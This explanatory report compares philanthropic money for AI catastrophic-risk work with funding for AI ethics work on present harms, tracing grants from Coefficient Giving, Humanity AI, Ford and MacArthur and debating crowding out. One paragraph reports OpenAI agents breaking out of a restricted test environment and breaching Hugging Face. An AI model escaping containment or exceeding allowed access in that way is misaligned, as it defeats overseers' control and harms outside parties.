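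The wiki also puts AI safety spending for 2024 at about $50 million, less than a third of what Coefficient says it committed that year. *Top 20 Foundations Funding AI Research*, a guide from Granted AI, which sells help with grant applications, repeats an annual figure of $46 million to $50 million. These numbers may cover only technical research, or only the grants that Coefficient had published when someone first added them up. Either way, using them in 2026 would underestimate Coefficient's yearly commitments by a factor of about twenty.

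Critics of AI safety tend to use much larger totals. Fortune (2025) reported that Nirit Weiss-Blatt, the scholar whose work David Sacks cited, had traced more than $1 billion from Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried to efforts against existential risk from AI. A post saved in the online bookmark collection *Test Information Space* shows part of her method. She pointed out that two earlier summaries, with totals of $500 million and $883 million, both omitted the Future of Life Institute's $665 million. She added that sum and put the totals at about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion.

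By October 2026 Weiss-Blatt's figure had reached $2.879 billion. It is more useful for showing who funds whom than for measuring total spending, because it includes transfers between groups and money that donors only expect to give. Suppose Coefficient gives $10 million to a training organization, which passes $5 million of it on to individual researchers. Both payments show who depends on whom, but adding them gives $15 million when only $10 million came from a donor. A forecast of what a fund will give by December may also turn out wrong, as the Longview estimate did, and if the fund later reports its actual grants, a careless reader may add them to the forecast.

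The broadest count comes from the Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group. According to a New York Post article quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, the group's report says that a network of donors centered on Coefficient has spent $5.9 billion and publicly pledged another $37.8 billion. The report also covers donations to political candidates. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) puts Coefficient's giving to all causes since 2011 at $7 billion, much of it for global health and farm animal welfare. Spending of $5.9 billion on AI alone is very hard to reconcile with Coefficient's own yearly figures, so the count presumably includes a lot of other work.

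Even in 2026, AI accounts for only about half of Coefficient's giving, which Smith reports is on course to reach $2 billion this year. A critic who attributes the whole budget to fear of AI therefore roughly doubles the true amount.

### Present-harms giving

No funder is as central to work on present harms as Coefficient is to AI safety, and no publication totals the grants the way Manifund's bulletin does for safety. The record consists mostly of joint announcements. One of the first large ones was for the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, a project of two centers at MIT and Harvard. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025) reports that the initiative had raised $26 million by 2017 from donors including the Omidyar Network, the Knight Foundation, the Hewlett Foundation and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman.

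In November 2023, US foundations including Ford and MacArthur pledged $200 million for AI in the public interest. Spread over five years, that would be $40 million a year, about a quarter of what Coefficient committed in 2024.

The largest pledge is $500 million over five years, made by Humanity AI in October 2025. The MacArthur Foundation lists its ten members as Doris Duke, Ford, Lumina, Kapor, MacArthur, Mellon, Mozilla, Omidyar, Packard and Siegel. Each agreed to make grants in one or more of five areas: democracy, education, humanities and culture, labor and the economy, and security. MacArthur uses "security" broadly, with examples that include driverless cars and automated decisions about credit, so much of the traditional work on unfair algorithms would fit there.

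Some of Humanity AI's money goes into a pooled fund that Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors manages, and the members give the rest themselves through what they call aligned grants. Omidyar Network's *Humanity AI launches $500 million commitment to mobilize civil society* (2025) describes these grants as "new investments across their respective portfolios". The members did not announce how much they would give each way, and they have some freedom to decide what counts as aligned. If Ford renewed a grant it had planned anyway and called it part of Humanity AI, the initiative's total would rise, but present-harms groups would be no better off.

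The pooled fund started slowly. Its first round of grants came in May, seven months after the pledge, according to Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026). Only $8 million of the $18 million went to named recipients, and the other $10 million was for an open call later in the year.

Of the $8 million, $3 million pays for AI Civics, a program led by the research institute Data & Society that will bring people to libraries to discuss how their communities should use AI. Most of the rest went to grants of $500,000 each. Gebru's institute, DAIR, received one, as did the AI Now Institute, the Center for Democracy and Technology, and TechEquity, which campaigns against economic harms from the technology industry. The Council on Foreign Relations also received one for policy analysis, and Kinfolk Tech received one for work on art, technology and memory.

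Humanity AI (2026) opened the $10 million call on September 10 and closed it on October 21. It invited proposals on education, labor, and the arts and humanities, but not on democracy or security, the initiative's other two areas. Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) offers grants of $75,000 to $1 million for up to three years and excludes projects that consist only of research. A union that wanted to challenge AI surveillance at work could apply. The call probably excluded university teams that wanted to measure how often police software misidentifies people, although studies of that kind started the field.

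The pooled fund is only a small part of what its members give. MacArthur Foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI By and For People* lists eight aligned grants from the foundation itself. The AI Now Institute receives $2 million for work on national security and AI, four times its grant from the pooled fund. The Brookings Institution and the London School of Economics also receive $2 million each. The smallest grants, of $500,000 each, go to Data & Society and to the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, which is building AI infrastructure for civil society. Separately, Mellon gave Emory $1.8 million for research on ethical AI, according to Emory News' *Mellon Foundation awards Emory $1.8 million to expand ethical AI research* (2026).

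These grants total about $20 million, or 4% of the five-year pledge, after one year. This total almost certainly leaves out some grants, because each member publishes its grants separately and a complete list would require going through ten sets of records. Still, nothing on the public record shows the members giving the average of $100 million a year that the pledge implies.

Even such a list would omit some of the members' work on technology companies. The Chronicle reports that the Omidyar Network has supported antitrust lawsuits against Google and helped petition California's attorney general to examine OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company. Someone who thinks the main harm of AI is the power of a few companies would count this as present-harms giving, but a search for grants with "AI" in the title might miss it. Omidyar also bought a stake in Anthropic with the stated aim of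 maintaining the company's ethical commitments, and that investment is even harder to classify.

All these sums come from American foundations. European donors pay for similar work, partly through the European AI & Society Fund, which pools money from several foundations. A total based only on the American announcements will therefore be somewhat low.

### Grants that mention AI but concern something else

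Campos and Schiff distinguish between AI as a tool that charities use and AI as a subject that charities try to influence. Foundations announce grants for both as AI funding, and donors often describe both as "human-centered" or "for the public good". The distinction greatly affects the present-harms total, because grants for AI as a tool are at least as large as grants for work on AI's harms.

The OpenAI Foundation's People-First AI Fund, for example, gave out $50 million in 2025, and *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) announces another $50 million for 163 nonprofits. Among the recipients, the Nashville Jazz Workshop plans to make its concert archive searchable, and a legal aid office in Bakersfield is testing AI tools for taking on new clients. The grants are unrestricted, so a recipient can decide not to use AI at all, and the foundation says it wants communities to help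 shape the technology. But few of these groups are trying to stop a company or a police department from doing harm with AI. In one year, the fund gave more than six times as much as Humanity AI's pooled fund awarded in its first round.

The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, another large donor, gave $73.5 million in 2024, according to its *Redefining AI Innovation With Social Purpose* (2024), and more than $75 million in 2025. A quick count might also put this money on the present-harms side, though the examples in Devex's *McGovern Foundation’s AI grants prioritize institutions over breakthroughs* (2025) include advice for small farmers and better forecasts for humanitarian medical aid. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers’ Influence* (2025) describes a larger project of the same kind, in which the Gates Foundation, the Ballmer Group and others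 have promised $1 billion over 15 years, or about $67 million a year, for AI tools that help public defenders, parole officers and social workers. Some AI ethics scholars would regard software for parole officers as a likely source of harm.

Humanity AI's grants raise a milder version of the problem. Protecting artists from companies that copy their work and studying how AI affects schools both address present effects of AI. But a donor could support both without funding anything on discrimination, surveillance or exploited data workers, the main subjects of AI ethics scholars' complaint. If the members divided their money equally among the five areas, excluding education and the humanities would reduce the yearly average from $100 million to $60 million. The actual division could be quite different.

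Some grants fit both categories. The Packard Foundation, a member of Humanity AI, has given $450,000 for the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists the 2026 portion under "Just Societies, Democracy, Rights, and Governance", although the grant's purpose is to bring scientists together to reduce risks from AI. It would count as present-harms work if grants were sorted by donor or program, but probably as AI safety if they were sorted by description.

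The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Donors Pour $583 Million Into Artificial Intelligence Programs and Research*, an early attempt to count all AI philanthropy, doesn't separate existential-risk work from work on present harms. Its total combines Elon Musk's $10 million for the Future of Life Institute with Hoffman's $10 million for the ethics initiative at MIT and Harvard. The total is a reasonable measure of donors' interest in AI, but it doesn't measure how much went to each side.

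### Governments and companies

Philanthropy is a small part of all spending on AI, and both communities also receive money from governments and companies. Granted AI puts the US National Science Foundation's AI spending at more than $700 million a year. Most government money for AI research pays for general computer science, but some reaches people who study fairness or safety. Without a breakdown by subject, the figure can't be added to either community's total.

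Joint projects are also hard to classify. The Alignment Project, run by the UK government's AI Security Institute, has more than £27 million for alignment research. Manifund names the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and Schmidt Sciences among its backers, along with Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. The partners have not published how much each contributed, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the money is charitable.

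Spending on companies' own teams is probably the largest gap in the data. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, reports that Anthropic will keep its research on safety and interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally, inside the company. Neither that research nor the work of other companies' responsible-AI teams, which deal with problems such as bias and offensive output, has a published budget that would allow a comparison. Including company spending could widen or narrow the difference in funding between the two kinds of work. It would also raise a different issue, since a company's safety team may do research that the company needs for its products anyway.

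### How the ratio changes with what is counted

The next table uses the figures above to compare the two kinds of funding under several definitions. Most rows use the yearly average of Humanity AI's pledge to estimate present-harms giving, because it is the only large figure available, though the money may arrive late.

| Catastrophic-risk funding | Present-harms funding | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient in 2025: $351 million | Humanity AI's yearly average: $100 million | 3.5 to 1 |
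| Coefficient in 2026: $1 billion | Humanity AI's yearly average: $100 million | 10 to 1 |
| All funders in 2026: $1.85 billion | Humanity AI's yearly average: $100 million | 18.5 to 1 |
| All funders in 2026: $1.85 billion | The same without education and the humanities: $60 million | 31 to 1 |
| Coefficient's identifiable grants in 2026: $527 million | Identifiable grants by Humanity AI and its members: $20 million | 26 to 1 |
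| Coefficient in 2026: $1 billion | Humanity AI's average plus three programs for AI as a tool: $292 million | 3.4 to 1 |

The row of identifiable grants is based on real recipients on both sides, but it exaggerates the gap. Coefficient's database, though incomplete, lists more than eighty grants for the year, whereas the figure for Humanity AI leaves out almost everything that eight of its ten members gave on their own. The last row understates the gap. Its present-harms total includes the People-First AI Fund, the McGovern Foundation and the 15-year program for frontline workers, so nearly two thirds of it pays mainly for putting AI to use. Adding the National Science Foundation's entire AI budget would bring the total to almost exactly $1 billion and make the two sides look equal, but most of the money on the present-harms side would then have little to do with present harms.

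Present-harms work also receives money from outside Humanity AI, including European grants and funding for work that foundations don't label as AI. If this giving is as large as Humanity AI itself, present-harms work would receive between $60 million and $200 million a year, depending partly on whether education and the humanities count. That assumption is a guess, but a generous one given how little Humanity AI has visibly granted so far. Catastrophic-risk funders expect to give between $1 billion and $1.85 billion in 2026, depending on whether funders other than Coefficient are included. Catastrophic-risk work would therefore receive between 5 and 30 times as much as present-harms work.

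The same method gives a range of roughly 2 to 8 times for 2025, which is less reliable because Humanity AI's members began their aligned grants only that fall. But catastrophic-risk giving more than tripled, and that accounts for almost all of the change from one year to the next. In 2023 the difference may have been modest, and a critic who complained then about a flood of money was describing much less than what followed.

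Both sums could soon be small compared with the charitable money coming from AI companies. Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund, which would hold $100 billion if the company were worth $2 trillion. Olson values the OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI at about $130 billion. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimates that the two companies' stock-market listings will create $370 billion in new charitable assets. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient, told Smith that spending a tenth of this each year would mean roughly $40 billion, but that he had "basically no idea" how much of it Coefficient would handle.

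These figures are values of shares, and most of the money has no recipient yet. Anthropic has named AI's effect on jobs as one possible use of its fund, and the company had already committed $200 million to studying and addressing that problem, twice Humanity AI's yearly average. If the fund focuses on workers, a company with close ties to effective altruism could become one of the largest donors to a cause that Ford and MacArthur also support.

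## Whether the two pools draw on the same donors

A gap between two pools of money doesn't prove that the larger pool drew donations away from the smaller one. Defenders of catastrophic-risk giving say it drew nothing away, because donors such as Moskovitz would never have funded work on biased software or the exploitation of data workers. That may be true of only some donors, so it has to be checked for each one.

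### What catastrophic-risk funders would otherwise have paid for

Coefficient Giving matters most here because it provides more than half of the catastrophic-risk money. Its main alternative to AI appears to be global health. For 2026, it originally set aside $175 million for programs recommended by GiveWell, a nonprofit that looks for the most cost-effective health charities. In July, its *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) announced an increase of $825 million, which is more than the entire rise in its AI giving between 2025 and 2026.

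On November 30, in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, Reid (2026) promised a further $1.5 billion for GiveWell's core grants in 2027 and $2 billion for malaria across 2027 and 2028.

Spending on both AI and global health could grow because the fortune behind it grew. The assets available to Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, rose by roughly 50% between the end of 2023 and December 2025. Coefficient Giving said that month that it would therefore spend more across its whole portfolio. The couple also want to give their money away faster. Some of the new AI money would probably otherwise have stayed invested and been given away in a later year.

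If Coefficient had spent less on AI and more on something else, GiveWell would have been the most likely to gain. Coefficient makes a global health grant only if it expects the grant to do a minimum amount of good per dollar, which it calls its bar. In July it halved the bar, so a health program now qualifies if it saves a year of healthy life for $100. According to the July announcement, changing the bar affects GiveWell's share more than other grants, because GiveWell can find many more programs almost as good as its best ones. Surplus money therefore tends to go to GiveWell. But the same announcement describes global health funding as a "fixed pot", which suggests that money not spent on AI would not automatically have gone to global health.

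Coefficient's expectations about AI have given it a reason to spend more on health now. It thinks advanced AI, if people manage it safely, could make the world so much richer that fewer people will need aid later, so money for malaria nets does more good today than it would then. It called this a secondary reason for the July increase, behind the prospect of more money from Good Ventures and other donors.

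AI ethics work would have trouble competing on these terms. At $100 per year of healthy life, a $1 million campaign against faulty face recognition would have to do as much good as 10,000 such years. Nobody has shown that such a campaign could, and its supporters would reasonably object that the value of a civil right is hard to measure in years of health.

Coefficient does use a looser test when it chooses whole fields to work in. Its *Strategic Cause Selection* lists three criteria: how many people a problem affects and how badly, how little attention it gets from others, and whether money can make a difference. Present AI harms don't obviously fail the second. Lead poisoning, which Coefficient chose partly because few donors cared about it, received only $10 million to $15 million a year before Coefficient started a fund for it in 2024. Work on present harms gets several times that, but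 far less than the $800 million a year that goes to tuberculosis research, which Coefficient treats as underfunded compared with cancer research. The first criterion, scale, is probably the greater obstacle, and Coefficient has given it more weight over the past decade.

Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, has also said that domestic causes are already comparatively well served, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. He was explaining why Coefficient doesn't do more for American democratic institutions, but the reason bears on AI ethics too, because much of the work that Ford and MacArthur support concerns American courts, employers and police departments.

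There is also no sign that Coefficient ever abandoned work on present AI harms. Coefficient Giving's *Cause Selection* dates its first focus areas to 2015 and 2016, when the Algorithmic Justice League was barely getting started and DAIR did not exist. Even so, a Coefficient program on automated discrimination is imaginable, since Coefficient was an early supporter of the movement to build more housing in American cities, a domestic policy cause whose benefits are also hard to measure in years of healthy life. But nothing suggests that such a program lost out to AI safety.

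It is harder to tell what Tallinn would fund if he didn't fund AI. His fund spent 86% of its 2025 money on AI, and the remaining $5 million or so is too little to judge from.

The reply is weakest for new donors. Coefficient Giving more than doubled the money it directed for donors other than Good Ventures in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Coefficient staff say in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that they advise dozens of other AI safety funders, some of whom could give billions. A newly rich person with a general worry about AI could plausibly fund either kind of work, depending on whom they ask for advice. Nobody has published what these donors would have done without Coefficient's advice, so displacement remains possible.

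The same staff post argues that AI safety lacks people who can find and judge good projects more than it lacks money. If so, the field currently has little need to win over donors who already support AI ethics.

### Whether Ford and MacArthur moved away

Present-harms groups could also have lost funding even if no donor gave money to AI safety. Warnings about extinction might have made discrimination seem minor to the foundations that used to fund work on it.

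Swoboda and colleagues relied on the December 2023 blog post that looked for such a retreat by listing grants from Ford and MacArthur to the Algorithmic Justice League, DAIR and AI for the People, a group that works on disinformation aimed at Black communities. The middle column of the table below gives the post's figures, and the right-hand column updates them to 2026 using the foundations' databases.

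| Funder and grantee | Grants in the 2023 post | Later grants |
|---|---|---|
| Ford to the Algorithmic Justice League | $210,000 (2019); $200,000 (2020); $570,000 over five years (2021); $1.33 million over three years (2023) | $710,000 over two years (2025) |
| Ford to DAIR | $1 million over three years (2021); $1.1 million over two years (2023) | $1.25 million over 21 months (2025) |
| Ford to AI for the People | $300,000 (2021) | None found |
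| MacArthur to the Algorithmic Justice League | $500,000 over two years (2023) | $250,000 over six months (2025); $500,000 over two years (2026) |
| MacArthur to DAIR | $1 million over two years (2021) | $800,000 over 22 months (2025) |
| MacArthur to AI for the People | $200,000 over two years (2021); $350,000 over two years (2023) | Tax records run only to 2024 |

Ford approved its largest grant to the League in August 2023, about three months after the extinction statement, and renewed its support for DAIR that same month. The Heising-Simons Foundation gave the League another $400,000 that year. Buolamwini complained in October about a shift in "the flow of valuable resources", but her own group, the League, was raising money very successfully that year.

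This evidence is thin, however. The post covers only eleven grants to three well-known groups, and Ford may have begun work on the August grants before the extinction statement appeared. The writer disclosed working in AI governance and feeling closer to the AI safety side, and concluded only that the worst and quickest losses were implausible, while slower and milder ones were still possible.

Three more years of grants allow a better test. According to the foundations' records, the League and DAIR together received about $3.1 million from Ford and MacArthur in 2023 and about $3.5 million since then. The 2023 figure differs slightly from the post's because MacArthur Foundation's *Code for Science and Society* lists a $450,000 grant to DAIR that the post omits, and lists $250,000 for the League where the post has $500,000.

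The later total may include money from earlier grants. Both groups used to receive grants through Code for Science and Society, a fiscal sponsor (an established charity that accepts and manages money for projects without their own charitable status). The League has since moved to another sponsor, and DAIR now receives grants in its own name. When a group leaves a sponsor, a foundation may cancel what remains of a grant and reissue it.

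Ford's records are consistent with that. Its 2023 entry, *Core support for the Algorithmic Justice League*, and its 2025 entry state the same purpose word for word, and the two grants overlap by ten months. Ford's 2023 grant, *Core support to the Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute*, overlaps by nine months with its *General Support* grant to the same institute. The $250,000 listed for 2025 on the MacArthur Foundation's page for the League's new sponsor, *Allied Media Projects*, could likewise be the missing half of the 2023 award.

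If the groups spent their grants evenly and the foundations reissued all the unspent money, about $1 million of the $3.5 million would not be new. The two groups would then have received less new money since 2023 than they did in 2023.

Funding has also changed differently for each group. Even if Ford reissued as much grant money as possible, it has given DAIR about $650,000 a year since October 2023, nearly twice the rate of its 2021 grant. MacArthur's support for DAIR fell from $500,000 a year in 2021 to about $436,000 a year in the grant listed in MacArthur Foundation's *The Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute*. Ford's 2025 grant gives the League $355,000 a year, a fifth less than the previous grant but still more than Ford gave in 2019 or 2020.

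AI for the People is the only one of the three that Ford seems to have stopped funding. Ford Foundation's *General support for continuing and deepening leadership* shows that the group's grant ended in March 2023, the month of the pause letter, so the alarm that followed the letter is unlikely to be the reason. Other foundations more than made up the loss. The grants listed in the tax records in Grantable's *Ai for the People Inc* total $465,000 for 2022, $775,000 for 2023 and $675,000 for 2024, and the new donors include the Surdna Foundation and the Kapor family's foundation.

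The pattern is similar when other groups are included. In October 2025 Ford gave $400,000 to a center on race and digital justice, and Ford Foundation's *Core support for A People’s Guide to Tech* records a 50% increase in January 2026 to Ford's $300,000 grant to that group, which publishes technology guides for community organizers. But the groups that are easy to find in 2026 are mostly ones that survived, and a small project that lost its funding in 2024 and closed would be much easier to overlook.

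Ford and MacArthur clearly did not abandon their best-known AI grantees. The evidence that they increased funding for those grantees is weaker. Interest in AI was rising almost everywhere in these years, so the League and DAIR might have expected much more than level funding. The foundations may have spread a growing AI budget over more recipients, as Humanity AI has begun to do, or talk of extinction may have held the budget down. Grant records alone can't distinguish between these explanations. A program officer's statement about why a proposal failed would be more useful than another dozen grant records.

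### Donors and grantees on both sides

The two kinds of work can compete directly wherever one budget pays for both. The clearest case among Humanity AI's members is the Packard Foundation's $450,000 for scientific dialogues on AI safety. The MacArthur Foundation is a less clear case. Its *Technology in the Public Interest* describes a program for AI research, journalism and governance that also funds exploratory work on AI, national security and geopolitics, a subject that catastrophic-risk groups work on too.

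Among its first grants, Humanity AI announced $500,000 each for the Council on Foreign Relations and the Partnership on AI, where companies, academics and advocacy groups work together. Both recipients work on subjects that a catastrophic-risk funder might also support, though neither grant is for preventing extinction.

Together with Packard's grant, these come to $1.45 million. If all of it would otherwise have gone to groups like DAIR, existential-risk philanthropy caused the change, and the true total, including unnoticed grants, was ten times as large, present-harms work would have lost about $14.5 million. That is roughly two cents for each dollar of the $649 million rise in Coefficient's AI giving. The loss would be serious, equal to 29 grants of the size DAIR received from Humanity AI, but still a small fraction of the sums in dispute. But this estimate covers only money that visibly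 moved from one side to the other, so it would not count money from a foundation that decided to stay out of AI altogether.

At the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, work on present AI harms is more likely to compete for money with useful applications of AI than with AI safety. The foundation's 2025 grants include $500,000 for the American Civil Liberties Union's foundation to analyze AI policy and test for discrimination online, and $400,000 for software that models how much carbon the ocean can remove from the air.

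Catastrophic-risk money occasionally pays for investigations of harm that AI has already done. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a restricted test environment and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in two outside groups to investigate. One was Redwood Research, which had received a $36.6 million grant from Coefficient the previous November, according to TNW. Redwood's chief scientist and two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. AI ethics scholars have long asked for outsiders to examine AI companies' failures, but few of them would rank a technology company among the most important victims of AI. Redwood's methods also would not help someone whom software had wrongly matched to a suspect.

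Government programs with a fixed budget are more likely to take a dollar from one kind of work for each dollar they spend on the other. The UK government's contribution to the Alignment Project could in principle have paid for studies of automated welfare decisions. But a donor's offer to share the cost of such a program may either persuade officials to move funds into it from something else or let them spend less on it and keep the savings for other research. Which happened in Britain depends on how ministers set the institute's budget.

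Some of the best-known cuts to AI ethics work happened at companies. Twitter cut most of its machine-learning ethics team in late 2022, and Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team in early 2023 during a much larger round of job cuts. Safety teams have been cut too. In May 2024 OpenAI dissolved the group it had created to work out how to control superintelligent AI. These decisions are poor evidence about philanthropy, because no charitable donor made any of them and cost-cutting and the rush to release products can explain all three.

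### Other reasons that money ran short

If a present-harms researcher lost funding in 2025, the federal government was a more obvious cause than Coefficient. In March of that year, Fortune (2025) reported on proposed cuts and recent layoffs at the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health, which threatened academic research on AI. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote that the United States "seems set on destroying its public research funding system" and that many scientists were looking for alternatives.

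These sums are large by the standards of AI ethics. If the National Science Foundation spends about $700 million a year on AI, a 10% cut removes $70 million, about 70% of Humanity AI's yearly average. Only part of the cut would come from research on fairness or surveillance. But a university team with a cancelled grant would lose income while Coefficient was preparing to triple its AI budget, and could easily conclude that the two were related.

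Federal cuts also affect AI safety researchers, but those researchers can turn to Coefficient or one of the funds it supports. A sociologist who studies welfare algorithms has fewer other funders to approach. The cuts could therefore widen the funding gap between the two communities even if neither took money from the other.

Cuts in public funding also send more applicants to private foundations, so a newsroom, a legal aid office and an AI research group may all apply to Ford in the same month. MacArthur's grants to Allied Media Projects, the League's present sponsor, show the range of competing causes. In 2025 MacArthur gave the sponsor itself $1.7 million over two years for general operations, compared with $900,000 over three years in 2022. It also gave $100,000 to a collective of undocumented filmmakers, partly to improve their digital security. At foundations of this kind, AI ethics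 competes for money with journalism, the arts and immigrants' rights, and hardly at all with existential risk.

Comparing AI ethics groups with similar nonprofits outside AI would help test for crowding out. If a civil rights group that works on housing lost as large a share of its income in 2025 as one that works on algorithms, AI safety is an unlikely cause. If only the algorithm group lost income, crowding out would be a much more plausible explanation. Nonprofits' tax filings appear late, so a comparison covering all of 2025 and 2026 won't be possible for some time.

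### The new AI fortunes

The argument that the two pools have different donors relies on donors' long-standing habits. Ford has long funded civil rights work, and Moskovitz chose his causes about a decade ago. But much of the money now coming from AI companies belongs to people without an established pattern of giving.

Anthropic listed its shares on November 19, 2026, at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion. At that valuation, the 5% of its shares promised to the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund is worth $75 billion. The seven co-founders have said they will also give away 80% of their equity, which Pollard puts at $112 billion (*Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, 2026). By comparison, the Ford Foundation's endowment for all its work is $16 billion.

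A small share of this money would greatly increase funding for AI ethics. If the Public Benefit Fund paid out 5% of its value each year, as many private foundations do, it would give $3.75 billion. Less than 3% of that would match Humanity AI's average yearly giving. But the fund may pay out more slowly. Olson reports that it will be a limited liability company wholly owned by Anthropic, and the payout rule for foundations doesn't apply to such companies. This form also lets it give money directly to people, not just to nonprofits. Anthropic says the fund's shares won't be used to fund lobbying or political donations, which may make it less useful to advocates on both sides.

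Anthropic's employees are another source of donations. The company has about 5,300 of them and says around half take part in its donation-matching program. Some early hires could have their gifts matched three to one. Anthropic also works with providers of donor-advised funds, accounts in which a donor sets money aside for charity, claims the tax deduction immediately and picks the recipients later. The money must eventually go to charity, but the donor may not have chosen a cause yet.

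The two communities are most likely to compete for these donors. An engineer with $5 million to give and no firm plan could support research on controlling AI, help for workers whom AI has replaced, or both. If an AI safety group persuades the engineer to give it money that would otherwise have gone to the workers, that is displacement in the full sense, even if Ford and Moskovitz don't change their giving.

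Nonprofits connected to effective altruism would start with an advantage, because Anthropic's founders and some of its staff have close ties to the movement. Pollard notes that some observers expect these nonprofits to gain the most. For many of these donors, the alternative to AI safety may be work on malaria or animal welfare, just as it is for Coefficient. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has arranged a larger supply of mobile phones so it can reach more recipients if donations surge. The head of Wild Animal Initiative, which funds research on wild animals' welfare, has already spoken to a couple of Anthropic employees.

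Groups that criticize AI companies, such as the AI Now Institute, might also turn down money from Anthropic's founders, or accept it and lose their supporters' trust. AI safety groups that inspect the companies have a similar problem, because their next donors may hold shares in those companies, as TNW points out. Moskovitz and Tuna, who invested early in Anthropic, moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally, their spokesperson told the New York Times. A fall in AI companies' share prices would also shrink budgets for monitoring them, whichever risks the monitoring groups focus on.

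The OpenAI Foundation is further along, and TNW reports that it plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026. Manifund's estimate of $250 million for AI resilience would be at most a quarter of that. The foundation hired Jacob Trefethen from Coefficient to lead its work on using AI to prevent disease, and Berger says the two organizations share many interests and compare notes. Medical research therefore competes strongly with both AI communities for this money. The foundation's grants to community nonprofits have mostly helped them use AI.

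Anthropic's first commitments as a company follow a similar pattern. Besides the $200 million for AI's effects on jobs, TNW lists $200 million in a partnership with the Gates Foundation and $150 million to place 1,000 fellows inside nonprofits. None of these commitments is aimed at reducing discrimination, surveillance or the risk of extinction, though Anthropic pays for safety research from its own budget.

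Gifts from individuals have barely begun. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until the spring of 2027. At least one co-founder will soon contribute to Trump Accounts, a federal savings program for children, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

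## Researchers, careers and research questions

AI safety money could weaken AI ethics even if all of it came from donors who would never have funded Gebru or Buolamwini, because it pays for people's time. A programmer who spends five years on alignment research can't spend those years auditing police software. The displacement rate therefore applies to working years as well as dollars.

### From a student group to a job

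Ahmed, Jaźwińska, Ahlawat and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe a hypothetical student's path into the field, which they say is close to one that real people take. The student studies computer science at an American research university and is interested in the technology's ethical consequences. Through a student organization, the student meets like-minded people and finds books such as *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's work on machines that surpass human beings. The student starts following online debates about AI and the future of humanity, decides on a career in reducing AI's risks, and takes a job at a technology company building large language models. In the evenings, the student reads forum posts about making such models safer.

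Displacement is quite plausible here. The student began with a general interest in the ethics of technology, so a campus group concerned with surveillance or biased software might have recruited the same student. The safety group recruited the student first, and nobody had to talk them out of AI ethics.

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, report the complaint that safety advocates have been better at recruiting college students, and that their message makes hiring easier for companies that cause present harms. They add that people on the safety side dispute that there is any imbalance of resources.

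Donors fund several steps on the path into AI safety research. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, MATS, which matches early-career researchers with mentors, and a similar program called ARENA get much of their money from a small circle of donors close to effective altruism. (Transformer's own main funder is Coefficient Giving.) Applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, and getting in is now nearly as hard as getting into Harvard. The community also attracts some people. Shazeda Ahmed told Hendrix (2024, *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*) that she kept meeting people in effective altruism merchandise who said they disagreed with some of the ideas but liked the community.

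Researchers also leave universities for higher pay. The average doctoral stipend in computer science is about a fifth of the median pay of OpenAI's technical staff. But OpenAI pays those salaries, so when a fairness researcher leaves for the company, philanthropy didn't cause the loss to AI ethics unless a donor-funded program helped the researcher get the job.

Some donors pay for established academics' time. Ahmed said that the FTX Future Fund, Bankman-Fried's grantmaking body, paid for some computer science professors to skip a semester of teaching and do research. By her account, they thought of the money as an ordinary grant and didn't ask about the ideas behind it. Such a grant displaces teaching first, and it displaces research on present harms only if the professor would otherwise have done some.

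The loss to AI ethics therefore depends on where the recruits come from. *Math for AI safety* (2026) invites mathematicians to pick a problem stated in mathematics they already know, and directs them to mentoring programs and to funders such as Coefficient. A topologist who accepts will probably do less topology, but hardly anyone recruited this way would otherwise have studied present AI harms such as wrongful arrests.

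Researchers who work on human language are a harder case because many of them study bias in language models. In 2024, Naomi Saphra of Harvard and Sarah Wiegreffe described the pressure on these academics to take up mechanistic interpretability, the study of models' internal mechanisms: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." Money seems to have changed what some of these researchers study, but it isn't clear how many switched or whether they gave up work on bias to do so.

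### The study of field-building

Ahmed had previously worked on China's social credit system. She and four colleagues at Princeton began studying AI safety in 2022, as Bankman-Fried's money was arriving. She told Hendrix that she wanted to know what such a tight-knit and well-placed community would do with the extra money. When they started, she thought the community might dissolve within a year, and wondered what the study would be worth then.

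The team asked how this community forms and sustains itself, examining career advice and web forums, AI forecasting, safety research papers, and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes the work as an ethnography based on observing the forums, forecasting platforms and competitions.

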